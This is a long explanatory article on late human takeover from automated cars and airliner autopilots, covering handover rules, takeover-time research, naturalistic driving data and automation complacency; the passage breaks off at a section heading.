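# Late human takeover in automated driving and flight when handover rules are unclear

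## What is a handover, and what must its rules settle?

Many new cars, and practically all airliners, can steer and hold their speed without anyone touching the controls. Most of them still depend on a person to take control when the automation reaches a limit, fails or makes a mistake. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found that they used terms inconsistently. They proposed defining takeover as the process by which one agent takes back control of all or part of the driving, and handover as the parallel process by which the other agent gives it up. When a car asks its driver to steer, the car hands over and the driver takes over, and the two processes need not start or finish together.

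People often take over from an automated system too late. They may have been looking at a phone, been startled by the event, or had too little time for anyone to respond. It may also be that nobody had decided when the system should request a takeover, what the request means, and who is in control until someone responds. These causes need different remedies, and a single accident can involve all of them. Telling them apart requires first knowing who was supposed to do what, and when.

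### Who watches, and who acts

For cars, the usual starting point is a standard from the engineering body SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which divides driving automation into six levels, from none (0) to full (5). Two questions separate the three levels that matter most here.

| Level | Who watches the road? | Who acts when the system cannot? |
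|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver, unasked |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The person in the driving seat, on request |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up the arrangement for drivers as "You Drive, You Monitor". Under SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the driver must supervise and take on the whole driving task "immediately" whenever the need arises. A Level 2 car may sound a request to take over, but none is guaranteed, so drivers are not meant to wait for one.

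At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that carries SAE's text, requires this person to respond to evident vehicle failures as well as to requests. "DDT" is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an industry explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, notes that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure unrelated to the automation, the feature may issue no request, so the driver must still notice evident failures without being prompted.

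Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must guarantee that it can reach a safe stop by itself. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but according to FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), a Level 3 system cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case within its operating conditions. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder, which a Level 4 system must handle without human help.

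Two aspects of the scheme cause trouble later. First, the level belongs to whichever feature is running at the moment, so a car can change levels during a trip. Second, the roles are the ones the design expects, whatever the person is actually doing, so SAE's standard still treats a driver who ignores the road as the driver. This is a sensible way to allocate duties, but it doesn't account for what the driver believes. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 "highly tenuous" from the driver's seat. They think people want to know whether the car can keep its lane, change lanes or get round a roundabout, and that they can't learn this from a level number.

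### How an airliner flies itself

Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022) describes three linked systems. The first pairs the autopilot, which moves the flight controls, with the flight director, which shows steering cues on the display for a pilot flying by hand. The autothrottle (autothrust, in Airbus usage) sets engine power. The flight management system stores the planned route and calculates the flight path and the speeds to fly along it.

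Pilots control these systems by selecting modes, such as "hold this heading" or "climb to this altitude". A strip across the top of the main flight display shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will engage automatically once a condition is met. *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, an article on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, notes that instructors teach pilots to read this strip after every button press, because the press shows only what the pilot asked for. The US rule for airliners, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, likewise does not accept the position of a switch as an indication of mode.

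A pilot can disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel or by overpowering it. On some aircraft types, about 25 pounds of force is enough outside the approach, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The autopilot can also disconnect without a pilot's command after a system failure, according to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*. In either case, the eCFR rule requires a warning that pilots can both see and hear and that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. Loss of the autothrottle requires only a caution. Under *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, from the European regulator EASA, a "warning" is for conditions that need immediate awareness and an immediate response. A "caution" is for conditions that need immediate awareness and a later response, and an "advisory"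 is for those that need awareness and may need a later response.

A Level 3 car normally issues a takeover request while it is still driving, so the driver has some seconds to respond. The autopilot warning, however, comes after the autopilot has disconnected, when the pilot already has to fly the aircraft. In cruise, the aircraft's height gives the pilot time to respond, but near the ground there is little time.

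### Where the seconds go

A takeover follows the same steps in a car or an aircraft. A limit arises, and the system detects it and alerts the human. The human then notices the alert, understands it, decides and acts, and the vehicle responds. Delay can occur at any step, and the human can do nothing about delay before the alert.

The first step in a handover is detecting that one is needed, and sometimes this never happens. The automation may not detect its own failure, or it may mask a growing problem by compensating for it. The FAA describes autopilots that worked normally while holding a sustained correction against uneven icing or a fuel imbalance, until they were at or near the limit of their authority. The crew saw steady flight. When such an autopilot disconnects, the aircraft can roll abruptly and surprise the pilot. The agency's remedy, known as "bark before bite", is to alert the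 crew early enough for them to disconnect the autopilot themselves, with their hands already on the controls.

An alert can delay a takeover if it is weak, or if frequent false alarms have led people to ignore it. Noticing the alert depends on where the person is looking and what they are thinking about. The person must then understand both what the signal means and what is happening outside, and someone who has been reading starts with no knowledge of the situation outside. Deciding whether to brake, steer or do nothing takes longer when the person doesn't fully understand the situation.

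The takeover itself takes time. Most of the experiments that Maggi and colleagues reviewed count a takeover only when steering or braking passes a set threshold, although the driver starts taking over when they look up. If the automation also disengages only at that threshold, it gives up control after the driver has begun to take it, and for a moment both act on the steering.

Aviation guidance assumes specific times for part of the chain. When manufacturers test an abrupt autopilot failure, the FAA normally allows at least one second for the pilot to recognise it. The test pilot must then wait another three seconds before starting to recover in climb, cruise or descent, or one second on approach, where the pilot is presumably watching closely. Below about 80 feet, the guidance assumes no delay after recognition. The total is therefore at least four seconds in cruise and two on approach,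 for trained professionals with instruments in front of them. These figures are test conditions that the aircraft must survive, not measurements of how quickly pilots react. According to the guidance, a slower failure, such as a gradual sideways drift in cruise, may go unrecognised for a significant period.

For cars, an ISO technical report that Maggi and colleagues summarise does the bookkeeping like this:

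remaining time = time budget − (takeover time + intervention time)

The time budget runs from the request to the limit or hazard. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first real control input, and intervention time is the time then needed for the manoeuvre. These terms may have different meanings in the original experiments. In the 2013 paper that launched this line of research, Gold and colleagues used "take-over time" for the length of the advance warning, which is the time budget here.

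### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, when it issues a request with a stationary obstacle 7 seconds ahead. The distance is 33.3 × 7 = 233 m. Assume that the driver stays in lane and brakes hard, at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration:

33.3² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 93 m

That leaves about 140 m to cover at full speed, so the driver has 4.2 seconds, rather than the nominal 7, to notice, understand, decide and get a foot onto the brake.

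With a budget of 10 seconds, the obstacle is 333 m away, the stopping distance is the same 93 m, and full braking must begin within 7.2 seconds. In general, the latest moment to begin full braking is T − v/2a, where T is the budget, v the speed and a the deceleration. At this speed and deceleration, v/2a is 2.8 seconds whatever the budget, so each second added to the budget gives the driver one more second before braking must begin. Lengthening the budget by 43 per cent therefore gives the driver 71 per cent more usable time.

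Missing the deadline by a little costs a lot:

| Full braking begins, 7 s budget | Full braking begins, 10 s budget | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 s | 7.2 s | Stops just short |
| 4.5 s | 7.5 s | 38 km/h |
| 5.0 s | 8.0 s | 64 km/h |
| 6.0 s | 9.0 s | 96 km/h |

The calculation overstates the available time by assuming that the brakes reach full force at once, but it may also understate it by leaving out steering around the obstacle. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the 4.2 seconds fall to 2.8. Only experiments can show whether a driver who was reading a moment earlier can take over in any of these times.

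### What an escalation protocol must settle

An escalation protocol is the set of rules for calling on a human for help. It sets when the call comes, how it becomes more urgent, how long the human has to respond, who is in control in the meantime, and what happens if nobody responds. A complete protocol covers six questions.

- What triggers the call? The Alliance's explainer names two triggers at Level 3: the conditions that the feature requires no longer hold, or the feature can no longer perform the driving task. The protocol also has to say which events fall outside the triggers, since those are the ones the human must catch alone.
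- What does the signal mean? A chime that might mean "hold the wheel" and might mean "you are driving now" leaves the driver to guess. The fixed grades of warning, caution and advisory are aviation's answer.
- How does it escalate? EASA requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses. Under the FAA guidance the disconnection sound should continue until the pilot presses the disconnect button or re-engages the autopilot (or uses some other acceptable means), so that silencing it normally takes a deliberate act on the autopilot's own controls.
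- How much time does the human have, and to do what? Maggi and colleagues find that SAE's 2016 definitions left open whether the driver must have the car under stable control before the system reaches its limit, or need only have started. At 120 km/h that is not a quibble. Vehicle rules now set some of these times in law.
- Who controls the vehicle meanwhile? This one is easy to underrate. If the car in the example begins braking gently, at 2 m/s², the moment it issues the request, the driver's deadline for hard braking moves from 4.2 seconds to 8.5. With the 10-second budget the car stops by itself some 55 m short of the obstacle, and it doesn't matter whether the driver woke up. The protocol also has to fix the instant at which responsibility changes hands: at the first touch of the wheel, at a certain steering force, or at the press of a button.
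- What happens without an answer? The usual reply is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows to a stop or pulls over by itself. It is less settled than it looks. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that a car on a wide shoulder with its flashers on has plainly reached a minimal risk condition, whereas it is ambiguous whether a car standing in a live traffic lane has. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the live lane may be the only place the car can physically stop.

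### Four ways an intervention comes late

When one of these answers is missing or wrong, or the human doesn't do what it requires, the human intervenes late in one of four ways.

The first is *no request*. This is normal at Level 2, where the driver must act without being asked, but it also happens at any level when the automation fails silently. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode struck a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h, the same speed as in the example). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The investigators also found that the driver was distracted by the infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation, so the missing request only partly explains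 the crash.

A *late request* is one that arrives with too little of the budget left. If the car in the example had detected the obstacle only 4 seconds ahead, the driver would have had to begin full braking within 1.2 seconds, and it would be unreasonable to blame the driver for missing that deadline.

An *unclear request* reaches the human without conveying that control is now theirs. Carsten and Martens describe how, in the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, a green steering-wheel symbol turned grey when steering assistance stopped working properly, in some cases with no sound. A driver who was properly watching the road would notice this only by chance, and might first learn of the problem when the car drifted. Airliners have the same weakness. The FAA acknowledges from service experience that mode displays alone may not draw a busy crew's attention to a mode change.

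An *unanswered request* is clear and timely, but the person does not act adequately before the limit. They may be asleep, absorbed in something else, or frozen. This kind looks most like human failure, but it also includes cases where the design encouraged the person to stop paying attention.

The kinds overlap. For example, a faint signal that comes two seconds too late is both unclear and late. To classify a real case, investigators need to know at least when the limit arose, when the signal began and when the human first acted, but they often lack this information. The NTSB complains that without a federal requirement for cars to record partial-automation data, the data remain inconsistent and often unavailable to investigators, regulators and even the manufacturers.

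## How long does a driver need to take back control?

Drivers in experiments take 2.72 seconds on average to take back control, which is soon enough to meet the 4.2-second braking deadline in the 120 km/h example. This average comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants.

That average combines experimental conditions with mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the difference comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the faster experiments, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, the car gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took control after nearly 20 seconds.

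These times also cover only the period up to the driver's first control input. Researchers most often define that input as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, according to *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019). Full braking comes later, so a driver with a takeover time of exactly 4.2 seconds would miss the deadline in the example.

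### What makes drivers faster or slower

To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a device in their hands. These are the average differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Handheld device, against none | +1.33 s | More than five |
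| Visual task with hands free, against no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
| Takeover request, against no request | −0.58 s | More than five |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic, against an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
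| Sound, against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Vibration, against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Holding a device adds over four times as much delay as a visual task that leaves the hands free. A model from McDonald and colleagues helps explain this. Physical, visual and mental preparation happen at the same time, and the driver can't act until the slowest has finished. Someone who is eating may know what to do long before finding somewhere to put the food. In another experiment by Zhang's group, moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request. When physical preparation takes longest, a clearer message would save little time.

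The type of alert matters mainly because people miss visual signals. A driver looking at a tablet will miss a symbol on the dashboard but still notice a sound or a vibrating seat. The grey steering-wheel symbol that Carsten and Martens criticised is therefore in the slowest category of alert if no sound accompanies it. Other refinements to alerts have done little to speed up takeover. For example, requests that indicated where the hazard was did not change mean takeover time, although Zhang and colleagues think they might still help drivers respond well.

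The figures for alerts reflect the effect of missing a signal much more than the effect of misunderstanding one, because experimenters usually want participants to know what the request means. For example, in the German simulator study reported in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath explained every symbol beforehand, told drivers that the system would recognise all of its own limits, and gave them a practice drive. Takeover times from such a study measure how quickly drivers take over when the rules are clear.

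#### When no request comes

Silent failures are harder to measure. In Zhang and colleagues' within-experiment comparison, drivers took 0.58 seconds longer to take over when they received no request. A simple average across all conditions misleadingly makes drivers without a request look faster, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75. This is because experiments without requests tended to involve Level 2 automation, where participants were supposed to be watching the road, while those with requests tended to involve Level 3 and a distracting task.

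Even the 0.58 seconds is probably too low, because experimenters usually leave drivers who never react out of the average, and drivers who hear no alert are presumably more likely not to react. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) cites an earlier review in which people driving manually took about 1 second to respond to a sudden event in traffic. Drivers using assisted steering or adaptive cruise control took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer than that when the automation suddenly failed. Google reported a much shorter average of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, over 272 events on public roads, but it was their job to monitor the car.

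#### The second time is easier

Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through more than one condition, so many of the published averages include people who had just practised. An owner whose car has driven itself without incident for three months is more like a driver at the first takeover than one at the second.

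Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, although they compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70 years old. They suggest that older people may react more slowly but make up for this by choosing to take over sooner or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

#### Putting the effects together

The same team fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which the effects multiply. Its baseline is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no other traffic to consider, for which it predicts 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the prediction is:

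2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 s

So even in traffic with a phone in hand, the average driver starts braking or steering about a second before the 4.2-second deadline, though slower drivers may not.

### Why more warning makes drivers slower

A longer time budget delays takeover about as much as holding a phone does. This is not a reason to shorten warnings, because drivers with more time choose to use some of it to check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and look at the situation before they act. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on manual driving between how quickly people *can* respond and how quickly they have reason to.

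They don't use all of it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier experiments and gave the mean takeover time for the four most common budgets. The last column is the difference between the first two:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
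| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The rows come from different experiments, so the differences between them are rough. McDonald and colleagues fitted a line through experiments with budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, and found that each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to takeover time. They also cite 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. Each extra second of budget also makes the braking deadline a full second later, so the driver gains roughly 0.7 seconds of margin. With a budget of 10 seconds instead of 7, the average driver takes over about 0.8 seconds later but has 2.2 seconds more margin.

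The same pattern appears in manual driving. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis of rear-end emergencies in which drivers acted 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later when they had an extra second before impact. They conclude that drivers respond to a takeover much as they respond to an emergency when driving themselves, but later.

Drivers also take over less well when they have less time. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues compared takeover requests made 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers took over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with 5 seconds they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Other experiments that McDonald and colleagues reviewed linked less warning to harder braking and swerving, less steady steering and more crashes. Drivers take over fastest when they are nearly out of time, so a quick takeover can be a sign of danger.

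The size of the budget effect is less certain than its direction. In a later meta-regression of 51 studies, takeover times also rose with the budget, but only by 1.8 per cent per extra second, or about 0.05 seconds on a three-second takeover. That analysis associated urgent requests with takeover times 37 per cent longer, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. It also associated alerts with takeover times 65 per cent shorter, a far larger benefit than they reported. Differences this large suggest that the result depends heavily on which experiments the analysts include and how they code them. Both literatures link shorter takeover times to lower-quality takeovers, with harsher acceleration, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes.

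Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier review that judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. They don't recommend a time budget themselves, because averages don't show how often the slowest drivers will crash. That reasoning seems right, and it applies equally to the averages in the table above.

### Why hands on the wheel prove little

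A car can easily detect whether a driver is holding the wheel, but it is much harder to detect whether the driver knows what is going on outside. A driver can take hold of the wheel several seconds before understanding the situation.

Kuehn and colleagues tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator of a German motorway. One group drove manually, a second monitored the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet and a fourth played *Tetris*, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. The automated car drove at 120 km/h and requested a takeover with red symbols and a warning sound. The automation kept driving until the driver switched it off, and braked hard if necessary to avoid the vehicle in front.

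After a highly distracting drive, it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90 per cent of drivers to look at the road. By 6 to 7 seconds the same proportion had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and by 7 to 8 seconds they had switched the automation off. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 per cent to look at a mirror and at the speedometer. Drivers who had been driving manually made these checks up to 5 seconds sooner. Even drivers who had been monitoring the automation were slower than the manual drivers.

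The last of these checks therefore comes between 5 and 9 seconds after the driver's hands are on the wheel. At a steady 120 km/h, the car would travel 170 to 300 metres in that time. The driver would be physically in control but might not know how fast the car is going or what is behind it.

A glance at a mirror is only a rough indicator of understanding. Some drivers look without taking much in, and others can judge their speed well enough without the speedometer. But the order of events is plausible, and it matters for an escalation protocol because a car that treats a touch on the wheel as proof of takeover may hand control to someone who is ready to steer but not to decide where to go.

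### When nobody is in a hurry

Most takeovers in a Level 3 car should be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton studied these in a simulator, where 26 people either watched the automated system or read a newspaper until they were asked to resume control, with no time pressure. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made takeover times longer and more variable. The researchers argued that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

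Eriksson and colleagues then compared simulator takeovers with takeovers in a real Tesla on English motorways. In the simulator, the median takeover took 4.56 seconds and the slowest 25.75 seconds. On the road, the median took 3.08 seconds and the slowest 15.41 seconds. In both settings, most people were fairly quick, but a few took several times as long.

#### How large is the slow tail?

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This shape suits reaction times because they can't fall below zero but can be very long. If *m* is the median and σ the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of drivers who take longer than *T* seconds is

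1 − Φ( ln(*T*/*m*) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet. Take a median of 4.6 seconds, close to the simulator result, and assume that σ is 0.5. For a limit of 10 seconds, ln(10/4.6) is 0.78. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.55, and about 6 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Now suppose that an absorbing task raises the median to 6.1 seconds. The same calculation gives 0.99, and about 16 per cent of drivers are beyond the limit. The median has risen by a third, while the number of slow drivers has nearly tripled.

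The answer depends strongly on σ, and the evidence about its value conflicts. In the 14 experiments that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution, that implies a σ of √(2 ln 1.123), or 0.48, which is close to the assumed value. But the middle half of the takeover times in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator spanned only 1.63 seconds, which implies a σ of about 0.26.

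| Median | Beyond 10 s if σ = 0.26 | Beyond 10 s if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 s | 0.1% | 6% |
| 6.1 s | 3% | 16% |

The smaller value doesn't fully describe the data either, because with it a takeover of 25.75 seconds would practically never happen, and one did. The real distribution seems to be narrow in the middle with a few very slow takeovers at the end, a shape that no single lognormal curve fits well. The figures of 6 and 16 per cent illustrate how a tail grows and aren't suitable for a safety case.

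#### Why slow isn't the same as failing

Eriksson and colleagues told their participants to take over only when they felt it was safe, which they said was meant to take the pressure off. A driver who finished reading a paragraph, checked the mirrors and took control after 12 seconds was following the instructions. With an obstacle ahead and a loud warning, the same driver might have needed only 3 seconds, so the 6 per cent should not be read as the share of drivers who would crash if they had only 10 seconds.

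Calculating failure rates from takeover times requires an experiment that sets a real deadline and counts everyone who misses it. Self-paced experiments have no such deadline, so they make drivers look slower than they can be. Urgent experiments have one but often don't count everyone who misses it. A participant who never responds has no takeover time, and no time longer than the time budget can appear in the data, so the published average leaves out some of the worst cases.

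### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Participants may have less reason to hurry in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them. Consistent with this, Eriksson and colleagues found that drivers were about a third quicker on the road than in a simulator, and attributed most of the difference to the setting.

Their comparison doesn't settle the question, however, because the two tests differed in other ways. Drivers in the simulator had to find and press a button on a touchscreen, whereas those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk. The 12 people on the road had completed extra driver training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before, while the 26 in the simulator had not. Those on the road also had a safety driver beside them, ready to prompt them.

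Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road, which they take as strong evidence that simulators are valid for this research. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists will almost always correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape. Because different people took part in the simulator and road tests, the study can't show whether a person who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

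The artificial schedule of takeovers in these experiments may matter more than the use of a simulated car. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, a request to take or give up control came every 30 to 45 seconds, with around a dozen takeovers in about 20 minutes. Kuehn and colleagues' drives lasted around five minutes each, and every drive included a takeover. Participants therefore expected a request, and Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that anticipation alone shortens takeover time by about half a second. Real drivers may go for weeks without a request, and their attention fades over time. The experiments also provide little evidence about extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which Zhang and colleagues think may be the source of accidents.

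For these reasons, simulators are more useful for ranking conditions than for supplying times for a design. Holding a phone very likely slows takeover on the road as well, but it is much less certain that the delay there is 1.33 seconds.

### Takeovers on public roads

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid many of these problems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 clips in which 364 drivers, across 99 vehicle models, took over from Level 2 advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the assistance disengaged. The cars were fitted with openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot was only recording while the manufacturer's own system drove.

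Many takeovers are unrelated to danger, such as when a driver wants to turn off the road or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips and removed these, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

That figure shows that the logged moment of disengagement is often not the start of the takeover, so an investigator who treats it as the start will get the sequence slightly wrong. It doesn't show that most drivers spot trouble well before the automation disengages. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and on many cars pressing the brake switches the assistance off, so the driver's action naturally comes just before the disengagement. The dataset also can't yield takeover times to compare with those from simulators, because at Level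 2 there is usually no takeover request to measure from.

#### Do drivers take over too late?

Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. They measured the safety margin as time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

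Much of this is physics. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + *s* × *b* / *c*²

so it starts to recover only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. The margin recovers at once only if *b* is above 100/30, or 3.3 m/s². Avoiding the collision takes half of that. A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² will stop closing after 5 seconds with 5 metres to spare, but time to collision will fall to about 2.2 seconds on the way. In the dataset, this successful takeover would count among the 78.5 per cent.

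A smaller margin afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the driver acted too late. Most of the conflicts also ended quickly. Wang and Zhou estimate that half resolved within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within 5. They counted a conflict as resolved when the car had stopped closing on the one ahead or had regained its earlier margin for at least a second.

Some takeovers left much less time. Wang and Zhou identified 749 takeovers with small margins, strong reactions or unusual vehicle movements, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40 per cent of those 323, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the car's logged data. A silent failure would look like this from outside, but the recordings can't show whether the manufacturer's own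 system had the same problem.

#### What prompts an unasked takeover

Wang and Zhou also found a pattern in when Level 2 drivers decide to step in. They first modelled how drivers brake after taking over. The model used looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap and reflects how fast the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. They then applied the model to the seconds before takeover to see whether the automation was approaching that vehicle in a way a human driver would not.

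Looming often exceeded what the human model predicted, and this made takeover more likely. For each 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. Including this excess only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, but the result fits the simulator evidence on time budgets, in which drivers respond to how urgent a situation looks rather than simply reacting after a fixed delay. A driver who relies on how urgent the situation looks will tend to take over only after the automation has used up some of the room for braking.

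Every clip begins with a disengagement, so the dataset omits cases in which a driver should have intervened but never did. Recording more driving would not add them. The drivers who contributed recordings had also chosen to install extra equipment in their cars, and may well pay more attention to the automation than the average owner.

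## Why are supervisors not ready when the moment comes?

Some drivers who need to intervene never do, even when the hazard is in plain view. Psychologists were studying the same failure in control rooms and cockpits long before cars could steer themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the standard account of why watching a reliable machine can be harder than operating it. It mainly discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

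### The operator keeps the hard cases

Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, such as handling abnormal conditions, and to watch the automation in case it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement takes away what the operator needs for both jobs.

Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to correct and when. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. After monitoring for a long time, the expert may perform like the novice. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

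People also lose their understanding of a process unless they use it and see the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it is running. Someone who must take over at once can only act on minimal information. The distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator had the same problem on a smaller scale, as they were slow to check their mirrors and speed.

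Monitoring is also difficult. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She describes a job reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

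Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and some steps are better supported than others. The studies she cites on manual skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they don't show how much an expert's skill declines after years of monitoring. Skill loss is also probably a smaller problem for a motorist who still drives manually to and from the motorway than for an operator whose plant runs automatically for months.

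### Attention goes where it seems to be needed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the monitoring part of the argument. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. In some conditions the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low, and in others the proportion alternated between high and low every 10 minutes.

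After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at catching an automated routine's misses when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The researchers called this complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

This suggests that boredom isn't the whole explanation. If watching had worn people out, those with nothing else to do should have performed badly too. More likely, people with three tasks neglected the one the automation seemed to be handling, which is a sensible way to divide attention as long as the automation misses nothing. The experiment doesn't refute the half-hour limit, however, because each session lasted only half an hour. Measuring detection in such short sessions also requires far more failures than a car owner would normally encounter.

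Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

A person can also watch conscientiously and still be unprepared. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task automated with an expert system, software that applies expert rules to a decision. When the software failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness (a poorer grasp of what was happening). Awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from working things out to passively receiving the results. Reminding someone to look at the screen would not reverse that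 shift.

### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

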